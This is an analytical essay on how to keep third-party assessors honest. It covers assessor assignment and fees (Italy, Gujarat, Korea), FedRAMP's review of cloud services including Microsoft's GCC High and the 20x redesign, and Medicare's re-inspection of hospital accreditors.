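### Comparing the remedies

The usual remedies each deal with a different part of the problem:

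| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer assigns the assessor | Shopping, and the fear of losing the client | Bribes and skipped work | Firms, which may get an assessor who doesn't know their product |
| Firms pay into a pool, which pays a fixed fee | Undercutting on price, and payment for a result | Leniency to attract clients, if firms still choose | Firms, through the levy |
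| Rotation | Long relationships | The value of a lenient reputation to the next client | Firms and assessors, which have to start again each time |
| A ban on consulting | Side income from the client | The assessment fee | Firms, which have to find another adviser |
| Public funding | Payment by the firm | Political pressure and budget cuts | Taxpayers |

Assignment has the best evidence, some of it from a nationwide reform in Italy. Italian towns must have their accounts approved by professional assessors, whom mayors used to choose. In 2011 Italy switched to a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current assessor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Before the reform, 57% of assessors got a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards both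 figures were about 1%. Towns with a randomly chosen assessor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

Italy's reform didn't include Gujarat's pooled fees, re-tests and bonuses, so its results are better evidence of the effect of assignment itself. But the reform also ended reappointment and set minimum experience requirements for larger towns, which may account for some of the gain.

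The main objection to assignment is that a randomly chosen assessor may know too little about the firm. Vannutelli's findings from Italy partly support this. The reform worked better when the new assessor had more expertise, though it worked best where the risk of capture had been highest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an assessor needs time to learn a client's business. Assignment can also be hard to maintain. In 2019 Italy's larger towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

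South Korea's experience is more discouraging but hard to interpret. The government introduced minimum audit hours and new checks on companies' internal controls at about the same time, so assignment can't fully explain the higher fees. An assigned assessor can also overcharge, because the company isn't allowed to leave. The researchers in Gujarat prevented this by fixing the fee. *Does excellence in corporate governance restrain audit fee* reports that fees fell when Korean companies regained their choice of auditor in 2023. By June 2026 the financial supervisor was warning that lower fees could mean worse audits, and planned to direct more assignments to audit firms that do good work (Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies*).

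There is much less evidence for a pool on its own. New York fixed the price of a vehicle test and garages were still lenient, although a pool would have to cover garages' income from repairs as well as tests to make a difference there. A fixed fee probably helps most when combined with assignment, and it has to be high enough for the assessor to afford to do the work. Gujarat's fee of 45,000 rupees was nearly twice the going rate.

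Rotation looks weak by itself. Gujarat already limited an assessor to three years with the same plant, and 29% of readings were still false passes. But rotation may help partly by ending the hope of reappointment. In Italy, random assignment helped more in towns where the previous assessor had been in a first term, and so could still hope for a second, than in towns where the assessor had been in a second term. This suggests assessors with nothing more to gain from the mayor had already been somewhat stricter. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring US companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

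Bans on consulting are inexpensive and common, but the case for them is mostly indirect. The New York garages illustrate the risk of combining a small testing fee with a large repair business. A ban should cover related companies and set a waiting period for staff who move between assessor and client, or the client can pay the assessor in other ways. The assessor still depends on the client for the assessment fee, so a ban works better alongside assignment than in place of it.

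Public funding does the most to separate assessors' income from the firms and people they assess. Some American states test vehicles at their own stations, where testers don't lose money when an owner is unhappy with the result. But governments often turn to private assessors because they lack the staff to do the work themselves. Public bodies can also depend financially on the firms they check. Mongabay India reports that industrial permits are the largest source of income for several Indian pollution boards.

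Since 2015, Gujarat's software has assigned assessors at random, but plants pay a fixed cost. The new guidelines also require checks on the assessors' work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these guidelines as part of what the experiment tested. The 80% fall in false passes came from the full package, so the state's version might do less well.

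The national rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) are harder to judge. They require random assignment of assessors and bar them from auditing their own earlier work. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets assessors carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm. If firms can use that clause to meet their legal duties, they can still choose their assessors.

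An official setting up a new scheme, including one under an AI law, may find that only two or three assessors are qualified. Assigning them to firms still helps, because a firm that can't choose its assessor can't threaten to switch. The overseer could keep each assignment for several years, so that the assessor has time to learn the product, and let a firm object once if the assessor also works for a competitor. Firms should pay the overseer rather than the assessor, at a rate that covers the work. Assessors will still be tempted to do less than they were paid for, and under either assignment or a pool this will go unnoticed unless somebody repeats some of the assessments.

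## Deciding what assessors examine and how long a certificate lasts

An assessor under no pressure from its client can still pass a bad product. It might read the firm's documents without testing anything, or test the product a month before the firm changes it. Officials therefore have to decide what evidence assessors must examine and how long their findings remain valid. FedRAMP, the American scheme for cloud services, has had to decide both for software that changes constantly, and it has revised most of those decisions since 2025.

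The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created FedRAMP in 2011, shortly after telling agencies to move their computing to the cloud where they could. Until then, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and two agencies could read the same security requirement differently. Under FedRAMP, one assessment is meant to serve every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

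### From baseline to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to sell agencies an online system for handling benefit claims. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the route through a sponsoring agency:

1. The company works out how much harm a breach could do. Limited harm makes the service low-impact, serious harm makes it moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm makes it high. Each level has a baseline, which is a list of security controls such as a second proof of identity at login or regular scans for known flaws.
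2. The company writes a security plan explaining how it meets, or will meet, each control.
3. The company hires an assessor, which plans its tests with the agency's input, carries them out and reports what it found. The company then adds a schedule for fixing the faults.
4. The agency reads the file, raises questions and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does, it issues an authority to operate, which lets it use the service. FedRAMP's staff then review the assessor's plan and report, and list the service as authorised on a public website.

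A service can therefore pass with known faults as long as the company has scheduled the repairs. That is reasonable because no large system is free of faults, but somebody has to check that the company makes the repairs.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also requires the company to bring an assessor back every year. For services on the older route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of controls, the assessor tests a core list of controls each year, along with any that failed last time, and must cover every control at least once in three years. Between visits the company reports to its agency customers, monthly under the old rules and every three months under the rules now replacing them. According to FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), the reports cover security incidents, planned changes and, for most services,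 weaknesses that the company has decided to accept. Every agency that uses the service must review each report.

### What agencies must presume, and what they can still demand

Congress put the scheme into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. Under one section, codified as *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), the assessment and materials in a FedRAMP file "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own authority to operate. A second agency that wants the claims system starts from the existing file instead of asking for a new assessment.

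The presumption covers only the evidence, so an agency doesn't have to presume that the service is secure. The agency is still responsible for protecting its data under federal information security law, and its head can add security requirements by finding a "demonstrable need" for them. An agency that finds the file wholly or substantially deficient must include its written reasons in the resulting FedRAMP file.

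FedRAMP (2026) also bars agencies from asking a certified provider for more material than FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a need for it and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies can still ask questions about what the file contains. The rule spares providers from filling in a different questionnaire for every customer, but it also means that a security officer who suspects a problem needs a senior official's approval to request extra material. The presumption expires with the rest of the act on 23 December 2027, unless Congress extends it.

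### Who the assessors are

FedRAMP (2026) accepts work only from assessors accredited by A2LA, the private accreditation body. A2LA checks each assessor every year and fully reassesses it at least every two years. An assessor must also complete at least two assessments every two years to stay in the scheme. This rule guards against the lack of practice that hurt the FDA's outside reviewers, though two assessments in two years is still not much practice.

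FedRAMP is a client-pays scheme, but a firm that has advised on a service can't assess it for two years. The ban covers only that service, so a firm could apparently advise a provider on one product while assessing another. During an assessment, assessors can also suggest improvements to the provider's security or reporting, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. Explaining how to fix a flaw seems reasonable, but the same assessor may have to judge the recommended fix the next year.

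### What the scheme has delivered

By April 2023 FedRAMP had authorised 300 services, and the 24 major federal agencies were using 1,478 FedRAMP authorisations, up from 390 in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, according to GAO. That is about five agencies per service, so agencies are reusing each other's assessments. But nine agencies told OMB they were also using services FedRAMP hadn't authorised, and GAO found that OMB wasn't monitoring this properly.

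Eight providers estimated the cost of getting authorised at between $300,000 and $3.7 million, averaging about $1.5 million. Agencies spent between $12,000 and $706,000 to sponsor a service. These estimates are hard to compare because some providers included the cost of rebuilding their systems, while one counted only its assessor's fee of about $367,000. OMB has since told agencies to report what they spend, as GAO had recommended.

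One provider complained to GAO that it had asked for updates on its file and heard nothing for several months. Two others said that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of them added that a strict reading could raise its costs significantly.

It is much harder to tell whether authorised services are safer. In 2019 almost half of the 24 agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but that is only their opinion. ProPublica reports that in 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which FedRAMP had authorised, and stole data and emails from people including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. One breach among hundreds of services doesn't give a failure rate, and a determined state can break into a well-run system. Judging the scheme on security would require breach rates for authorised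 and unauthorised services, and GAO's report covers neither.

### Microsoft's GCC High

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, also published a detailed account in 2026 of how FedRAMP reviewed GCC High, a version of Office 365 for more sensitive government data. The account draws on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

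The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor had examined it, and the file reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts it. They began with the product's email service, Exchange Online. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but it did not show where along the data's path the encryption happens. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 without having got past Exchange. Over those three and a half years, it had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review, about 12 weeks' work for one person.

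A new director restarted the review in the summer of 2024. His team set aside the argument about diagrams and asked for other evidence. They got through only two of the product's many services but found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. Agencies had been free to use the product during the review, and the team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using it.

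Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He wrote that Microsoft had supplied extensive technical material, that the service is audited every year, and that a schedule for fixing the remaining faults is standard practice. He is right that such schedules are standard. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had never received the second team's findings. John Bergin, its contact with FedRAMP, argued that there was no standard for the diagrams, so Microsoft couldn't know how much detail was enough. That would be a fair complaint about any scheme that relies on documents, but FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

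GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memo on FedRAMP, thinks the public expects more than that. GSA's position would be easier to defend if agencies could judge security themselves, but by law they must presume that the file is adequate, and ProPublica found that they often lack the staff for a thorough review. When they do, only assessors paid by the provider test the service.

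The review took so long partly because the two sides were arguing about a document. The second team seems to have learned more in a few months by asking for different evidence, but this didn't change the outcome because too many agencies already depended on the product. An overseer that lets customers use a product during its review should limit how many can do so, or set a date when the permission expires.

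### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x. Providers on this route don't need a sponsoring agency, which four providers had told GAO was hard to find. They measure their security against Key Security Indicators instead of describing it in paragraphs. These indicators are outcomes that the providers' own systems should check automatically and often.

The new rules, which will also apply to Rev5 services from 2027, distinguish whether a provider has done what its documents describe from whether it works, two questions that the old files tended to merge. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the provider first has to show that the rules blocking unwanted traffic are in place, and then that they are blocking traffic, for instance with counts of what got through and what didn't. Assessors have to inspect the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not just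 documents and screenshots. They no longer write a separate report. Their summaries go into the provider's own file, and they must check that the provider hasn't changed their meaning.

FedRAMP opened the new route to everyone in the summer of 2026. It will stop taking Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status to end by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*). The three impact levels have become Classes B, C and D, and Class A is a new entry level. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate.

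Early results mostly concern speed. According to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, one pilot opened in November 2025 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026. According to Will's (2026) *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, by early November FedRAMP had issued seven full Class A certificates and one full Class C certificate, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. The Class C route had opened on 31 August, so Perplexity probably waited about two months. Another 12 products held Class B pilot certificates, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, held Class C pilot certificates. Nearly 100 were in the queue.

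Two months is a great improvement on five years, although GCC High was an extreme case and a far bigger product. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show it. Nobody will know whether the new checks catch more faults than the old ones until someone independently tests a batch of certified services or hackers exploit faults in them.

ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Even if it oversaw only the 300 services it had authorised by April 2023, it would have about $33,000 a year for each. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. Automated checks may be the only way for such a small staff to monitor them all, which is a good argument for 20x as long as somebody reads the results.

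### Documents or direct tests

Officials designing other schemes face the same choice of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a bad service can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's written plan | What the provider intends to do | The plan leaves something out, or staff ignore it |
| A demonstration or screenshot | That a measure worked once, on the system shown | The provider picks what to show |
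| The assessor's own test of a sample | That the measure works on the items tested | The faults are somewhere else |
| A penetration test, in which testers try to break in | Whether these testers could get in, in the time they had | A real attacker has more skill or more time |
| Automated checks on the provider's systems | That the measure works wherever the check looks | The check is wrong, or somebody has altered it |

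Reviewing documents costs little, and assessors need them because a security plan contains claims to test. But FedRAMP now warns assessors that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works". Documents can also omit things that a reader wouldn't think to ask about. The security plan for GCC High that Microsoft gave the Justice Department didn't mention that the company used engineers based in China to maintain its government cloud. Department officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica, although Microsoft says it had told the department before 2020.

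Automated checks are much harder to satisfy with well-written documents. But the provider usually builds and runs them, so the assessor's main job becomes testing the checks. One way is to plant a fault, such as an unpatched server or an account that should have been closed, and see whether the check reports it. A provider might reasonably refuse to allow this on a live system holding federal data, but it could allow it on a test copy.

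### Whether to give warning, and how much to test

FedRAMP assessments follow a schedule that the provider has agreed to, so it has time to prepare. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and told others to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. The department hasn't charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself. If the allegation is true, even a live demonstration could mislead an assessor, because the firm knew when it would happen.

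In Gujarat, the staff who re-tested the assessors' pollution readings arrived without warning. Surprise tests are harder to run on a cloud service, because the provider's staff might mistake the testers for real attackers and shut down a system that agencies need. The Rev5 rules require a simulated attack every year for moderate and high-impact services, and the date could be shared with only a few managers. Continuous checks provide some of the benefit of surprise, because the provider has to meet the requirements every day.

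The overseer can also run simple tests itself at almost no cost. Since January 2026, FedRAMP has required every certified provider to follow rules on receiving and handling messages from FedRAMP. On 7 July, six days after the grace period ended, FedRAMP tested the providers' security inboxes.

How much an assessor should test depends partly on the chance of missing a failure. If a provider runs 1,000 servers and has failed to patch 20 of them, an assessor who tests 50 at random has a little over a one-in-three chance of missing all 20. Testing 150 cuts that chance to about 4%. An automated check of all 1,000 will find the unpatched servers every time, but only if the provider's inventory lists every server. Forgotten servers are the most likely to be unpatched, and neither method will find them unless the assessor also searches for servers missing from the inventory.

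FedRAMP lets providers use representative samples if they explain how. Having the assessor draw the sample would be safer, since a provider can usually guess which servers are in good condition. Sampling works well for similar components, such as servers built from the same template. When a system has a few unusual components, the assessor should examine all of them.

### A fixed term or expiry on change

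The simplest rule is to issue certificates for a fixed term, after which the firm must pass the assessment again. Everyone knows when a certificate expires, and assessors can plan their work. A fixed term suits products that stay the same, such as coffee pots, much better than it suits cloud software and AI models.

If a control on Rev5's three-year rotation is equally likely to fail at any time, a failure will go 18 months on average before an assessor tests the control again. Yearly testing cuts this to six months. Under 20x, the assessor covers every indicator each year, and automated checks should find most failures in between.

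Alternatively, a certificate can lapse when the product changes significantly, but someone then has to decide which changes are significant. Under FedRAMP's older procedure, the provider met the agency to discuss a significant change and its risks. Unless the two agreed that the change was routine, the provider had to write a formal request and engage an assessor. FedRAMP (2026) now has the provider classify its own changes as routine, adaptive or transformative and follow the notification rules for each type. Only a move to another certification class needs a new assessment.

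Waiting for permission can also prolong security weaknesses. A provider that needs an assessor before it can replace a weak encryption system may leave the weak one running for months. FedRAMP (2026) wants most Rev5 providers to adopt the new process by the end of 2026, to reduce the burden on agencies and give them new features sooner. It says the process still requires strict management of changes.

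The provider decides how significant its own changes are and, like Boeing with MCAS, has reasons to play them down. An overseer could reduce this risk by listing changes that always count as major, such as a new data centre, a new encryption system or a new subcontractor with access to customers' data. The provider could make such a change at once, but the certificate would stop covering the changed part unless an assessor examined it within, say, 90 days. Each year, the overseer could also check how the provider had classified its other changes by reviewing a random sample of its change records.

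## Checking the assessors' work

To learn how often assessors pass a firm that should fail, an overseer has to examine some of the same firms again, even if it chose the assessors carefully and told them what to examine. The researchers in Gujarat did this with pollution readings. Medicare began doing it with hospitals after 1972, when Congress ordered the health department to check the Joint Commission's work and report the results every year.

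### The Joint Commission's special position

The 1965 law that created Medicare accepted accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private organisation. It also barred federal officials from setting health and safety standards for hospitals higher than the Commission's own, in deference to the expertise of professional bodies. The Commission's standards were therefore the most the government could require of the hospitals it paid. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists chose 21 of the Commission's 29 board members.

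In 1972 Congress removed the ceiling and ordered the checks, but it left the Joint Commission's authority in the statute, so officials could not withdraw it. All other assessors had to apply to CMS, the Medicare agency, for approval, and CMS could put them on probation. For the Joint Commission's hospital programme, CMS could only make recommendations.

This mattered most for fire safety. From 1995 the Joint Commission let hospitals assess their own compliance with the fire code and draw up plans to fix any faults. Surveyors didn't record outstanding faults if the hospital was keeping to a plan the Joint Commission had approved. In its report for fiscal 2002, CMS recommended that hospitals use qualified people, such as fire marshals and architects, for these self-assessments. The Joint Commission replied that its own, more general requirement was sufficient, and CMS couldn't overrule it.

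GAO suggested in 2004 that Congress give CMS the same powers over the Joint Commission as over other assessors. The Joint Commission didn't object, and GAO records that Congress made the change in 2008. Four assessors were competing for general hospitals by fiscal 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025):

| Assessor | Accredited hospitals | First surveys | Renewal surveys | Refusals |
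|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 2,922 | 35 | 878 | 4 |
| DNV | 392 | 42 | 125 | 13 |
| CIHQ | 115 | 14 | 54 | 4 |
| ACHC | 80 | 2 | 36 | 0 |

The Joint Commission still had 83% of the hospitals. It refused four after 913 surveys, while DNV refused 13 after 167. An assessor has to refuse any hospital with a serious fault at its first survey, and DNV did proportionately more first surveys. That explains some of the gap but not obviously all of it, since DNV refused more hospitals even relative to its first surveys. These figures cover one pandemic year, and refusals alone don't show whether an assessor is strict or has weak applicants. CMS also found that some assessors had recorded serious faults as minor ones, which would make refusals rarer than they should be.

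### How re-inspection works

CMS calls its re-inspections validation surveys. It picks hospitals that an assessor has just surveyed, and state inspectors fully survey each one within 60 days. CMS staff then compare the two sets of findings. In the surveys GAO studied, two experts such as nurses compared the findings on patient care, and two such as engineers compared those on the building. They judged whether the assessor had recorded faults comparable to those the state inspectors found and, if it hadn't, whether the faults probably existed when the assessor visited. CMS discussed disputed cases with the Joint Commission, but it had no written protocol for these judgements.

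Only serious faults count, meaning those that substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. CMS summarises the results as a disparity rate:

*disparity rate = (hospitals where the state found a serious fault − hospitals where the assessor found a comparable one) ÷ hospitals re-inspected*

If the state re-inspects 200 hospitals and finds serious faults at 60, and the assessor had found comparable faults at 22 of those 60, the assessor's miss rate is (60 − 22) ÷ 200, or 19%. CMS now counts a hospital as a miss if the assessor overlooked even one serious fault there.

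The disparity rate has a weakness because it divides by all the hospitals, not just those with serious faults. When GAO examined the system, a rate of 20% triggered a review of any assessor except the Joint Commission's hospital programme. But if fewer than 20% of hospitals have serious faults, an assessor can miss all of them and still stay below that threshold. GAO gave the example of 79 hospitals, 14 of which have serious faults. An assessor that misses all 14 has a disparity rate of 18%.

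The threshold had no empirical basis. A CMS official told GAO that it reflected what the agency believed Congress would find acceptable. An overseer that uses this formula should also publish the share of faulty hospitals that the assessor missed because, unlike the formula's result, that share doesn't fall when the sample includes more good hospitals.

### GAO's comparison

GAO examined 500 re-inspections of hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission in fiscal 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious faults at 157 of the hospitals (31%), and the Joint Commission had missed the problem at 123 of those 157 (78%). The disparity rate, meaning the share of all re-inspected hospitals where the Joint Commission missed a serious fault, was about 25% overall and above 20% in each of the three years.

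Counting individual faults instead of hospitals gives a slightly lower figure:

| Type of serious fault | Found by state inspectors | Missed by the Joint Commission | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical environment, including fire safety | 107 | 87 | 81% |
| Patient care and its management | 134 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 241 | 167 | 69% |

At one Alabama hospital, the Joint Commission missed emergency exits without emergency lighting and a fire alarm system that nobody had inspected that year. At a Texas hospital, it missed poor supervision of outside nurses and breaches of the law on preparing and giving drugs.

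The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the most important fact was that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. His figure is right. Inspectors checked 22 requirements at each of 500 hospitals, and the hospitals failed 241 of those 11,000 checks. But the failures were spread over 157 hospitals, so nearly a third of the hospitals had at least one serious fault. The 98% also measures how good the hospitals were, whereas GAO was asking how well the Joint Commission found the bad ones.

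The Joint Commission argued more convincingly that GAO had counted the faults that state inspectors found and the Joint Commission missed, but not the ones it found and they missed. Hospitals may also have fixed some of the faults the Joint Commission found before the state inspectors arrived. Without those cases, nobody can say which inspectors were better overall. But for an overseer, the two kinds of miss don't cancel out, because catching a fault at one hospital doesn't protect patients at another.

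In *'Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,' expert says*, the Joint Commission's representative VanAmringe accepted that it needed to assess fire safety better, but doubted that every difference in GAO's report put patients at risk. The two sets of inspectors also used different editions of the fire code, and the Joint Commission's was newer, although CMS says it allowed for this. Even if we exclude the physical environment, the Joint Commission missed 60% of the serious faults.

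The state inspectors also weren't a reliable yardstick. They found serious faults in more than 45% of their surveys in California, Illinois and Ohio, in fewer than 10% in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana, which carried out at least 15. If Louisiana's hospitals were like those in the rest of the sample, the chance of finding no serious faults in 15 surveys would be about one in 260, so its inspectors were probably more lenient. The assessor looks better when inspectors overlook faults, so the true number of misses may well have been higher.

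GAO did not extend its results to all accredited hospitals because CMS's method gave some hospitals a better chance of selection than others, and many re-inspections produced no usable result. In 2002 CMS selected 235 hospitals but got usable surveys from 112. If the other 123 differed from those 112, the results would be skewed.

By then the Joint Commission was changing its survey process, and it planned to make all surveys unannounced from 2006. In 2003, under the old process, it surveyed 1,524 hospitals and issued no preliminary denials of accreditation. When it piloted the new process at 18 hospitals, it issued two. GAO thought the pilot result proved little, because the hospitals weren't a random sample and observers from head office had accompanied the surveyors.

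### Recent disparity rates

The rates didn't fall after CMS gained its new powers. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) gives the averages for all assessors in fiscal 2019 and the change from the year before:

| Type of facility | Disparity rate, 2018 | Disparity rate, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 38% | 45% |
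| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 41% | 46% |
| Ambulatory surgical centres | 41% | 34% |
| Hospices | 16% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 19% | 8% |

The hospital figure is much higher than the 25% in GAO's sample, but this doesn't prove that assessors got worse. States must have found serious faults in at least 42% of hospitals in 2019, compared with 31% in GAO's sample, because the disparity rate can't exceed the share of hospitals with such findings. State inspectors may have become stricter, or hospitals may have had more faults. Plunkett notes in *2020 Report to Congress* that the misses were concentrated in the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights, so the areas of weakness hadn't changed much.

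Some of the yearly changes involve very few hospitals. States re-inspected 21 psychiatric hospitals in 2018 and 20 in 2019, so the rise from 38% to 45% means one more hospital had a missed fault.

There are no useful later figures. CMS suspended re-inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after covering only 45 hospitals that fiscal year, and said in June 2026 that the suspension was continuing. Its next report to Congress is due to cover 2022 to 2024.

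CMS has been testing a different check, in which state inspectors accompany the assessor's surveyors and score their work. It ran 30 of these visits in fiscal 2019, paused them that August and resumed them in fiscal 2024. The visits spare the hospital a second inspection and avoid disputes about whether a fault appeared between two inspections. But surveyors are likely to be more careful when watched, as GAO saw in 1999 among state inspectors of nursing homes. The visits can therefore show whether surveyors know how to do the job, but not how much they miss on an ordinary day.

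Money is one reason for the change. According to CMS's *Spotlight* (2026), the agency's annual budget for surveys has been flat since fiscal 2015 while complaints have grown. In autumn 2025 CMS began comparing assessors' findings with state findings at facilities where accreditation doesn't yet count towards Medicare, to see whether it could rely on assessors there too. Running that test before delegating more is sensible, but it would be odd to extend the system while the main check on the existing one is suspended.

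### Whether patients do better

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compares patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspect instead. It uses records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusts for differences in patients' health and in hospitals' size, type and location.

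| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | +0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
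| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 stars (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation wasn't associated with lower mortality. The difference in medical deaths was 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, which didn't meet the strict threshold they had set because they were making several comparisons. A stricter threshold is good practice in that case, but the result is still compatible with a real benefit. Accreditation may not be the cause of any gap, though. Accredited hospitals tend to have more resources, while 93% of the state-inspected ones had fewer than 100 beds, and it is hard to adjust fully for a difference that large.

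The choice of assessor made no consistent difference. The death rate for medical patients was 10.1% at Joint Commission hospitals and 10.3% at hospitals with other assessors, a gap that could easily be chance. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large Joint Commission hospitals with 97 that use DNV, which visits every year instead of every three. Only one of 24 measures differed significantly: Joint Commission hospitals had fewer deaths from heart failure. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one such result by chance.

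Other research is more favorable to accreditation. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, 15 of the 24 studies of patient outcomes reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none reported overall harm. But several of the underlying studies compared hospitals that followed an assessor's standards closely with hospitals that didn't, and close compliance may be a sign that a hospital is well run rather than the reason it is. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), by the Joint Commission's own researchers, examined 16 measures of the quality of care. Lam and colleagues describe the advantage it found for accredited hospitals as marginal.

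It may seem strange that state inspectors find so many faults that assessors miss, yet patients at state-inspected hospitals do no better. There are several possible explanations:

- Both groups of hospitals get inspected. Lam and colleagues could compare accreditation with state inspection, but not with having no inspection at all. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a note from the US health research agency's patient safety site, suggests that the two systems may have become similar.
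- Many of the missed faults rarely affect deaths within 30 days. An unlit fire exit does no harm until there is a fire, and then it could kill many people at once.
- The effects may be too small to see. If a missed fault raised medical deaths from 10% to 10.5% at a quarter of accredited hospitals, the average for all of them would rise by only about 0.13 points. The study couldn't reliably detect that.
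- Lawsuits, insurers and competition between hospitals also push them to improve, whoever inspects them.

Lam and colleagues also mention a study by Barnett and others, which found that patients were less likely to die if they were admitted during a week when the Joint Commission made an unannounced visit. Mortality then returned to its usual level. Staff seem to take more care while inspectors are in the building. This suggests that hospitals can do better, but also that inspectors see better care than usual even when they arrive unannounced.

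Outcome figures therefore can't replace re-inspection. An overseer that relied on death rates would need millions of patient records to detect a difference, and by then some patients would already have been harmed. But a low disparity rate doesn't prove that the requirements themselves protect anyone, so outcomes are worth studying too.

### The 2026 rule on assessors

CMS started to investigate its assessors after a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2017 raised concerns about their surveys and about the consulting they sell. According to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), the Joint Commission has had an affiliate since 1986 that advises hospitals. Assessors' consulting can include mock surveys with a written report. CMS accepts that this advice can improve care, but points out that hospitals can buy it from consultants who don't also decide whether the hospitals pass.

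In February 2024 CMS proposed several changes:

- An assessor couldn't sell consulting to a hospital before its first survey, in the 12 months before its next scheduled survey, or in response to a complaint about it. Assessors would also have to report on their consulting business.
- Anyone who had worked for a hospital or had an interest in it during the previous two years could take no part in its survey.
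- Assessors would have to use the wording of Medicare's own conditions as their minimum standard, although they could add stricter requirements.
- Surveyors would have to take CMS's online training.
- Two measures, an outcome disparity rate and a process disparity rate, would replace the single disparity rate. An assessor with poor results would have to submit a plan to correct them, which the public could see.

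CMS published the final rule on 16 June 2026, and it takes effect a year later. CMS estimates that the rule will cost about $2.6 million a year (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, 2026). The rule restricts certain kinds of consulting and requires more training and stronger checks on assessors, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. CMS was also worried about assessors giving hospitals advance notice of surveys (Slater, *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, 2026).

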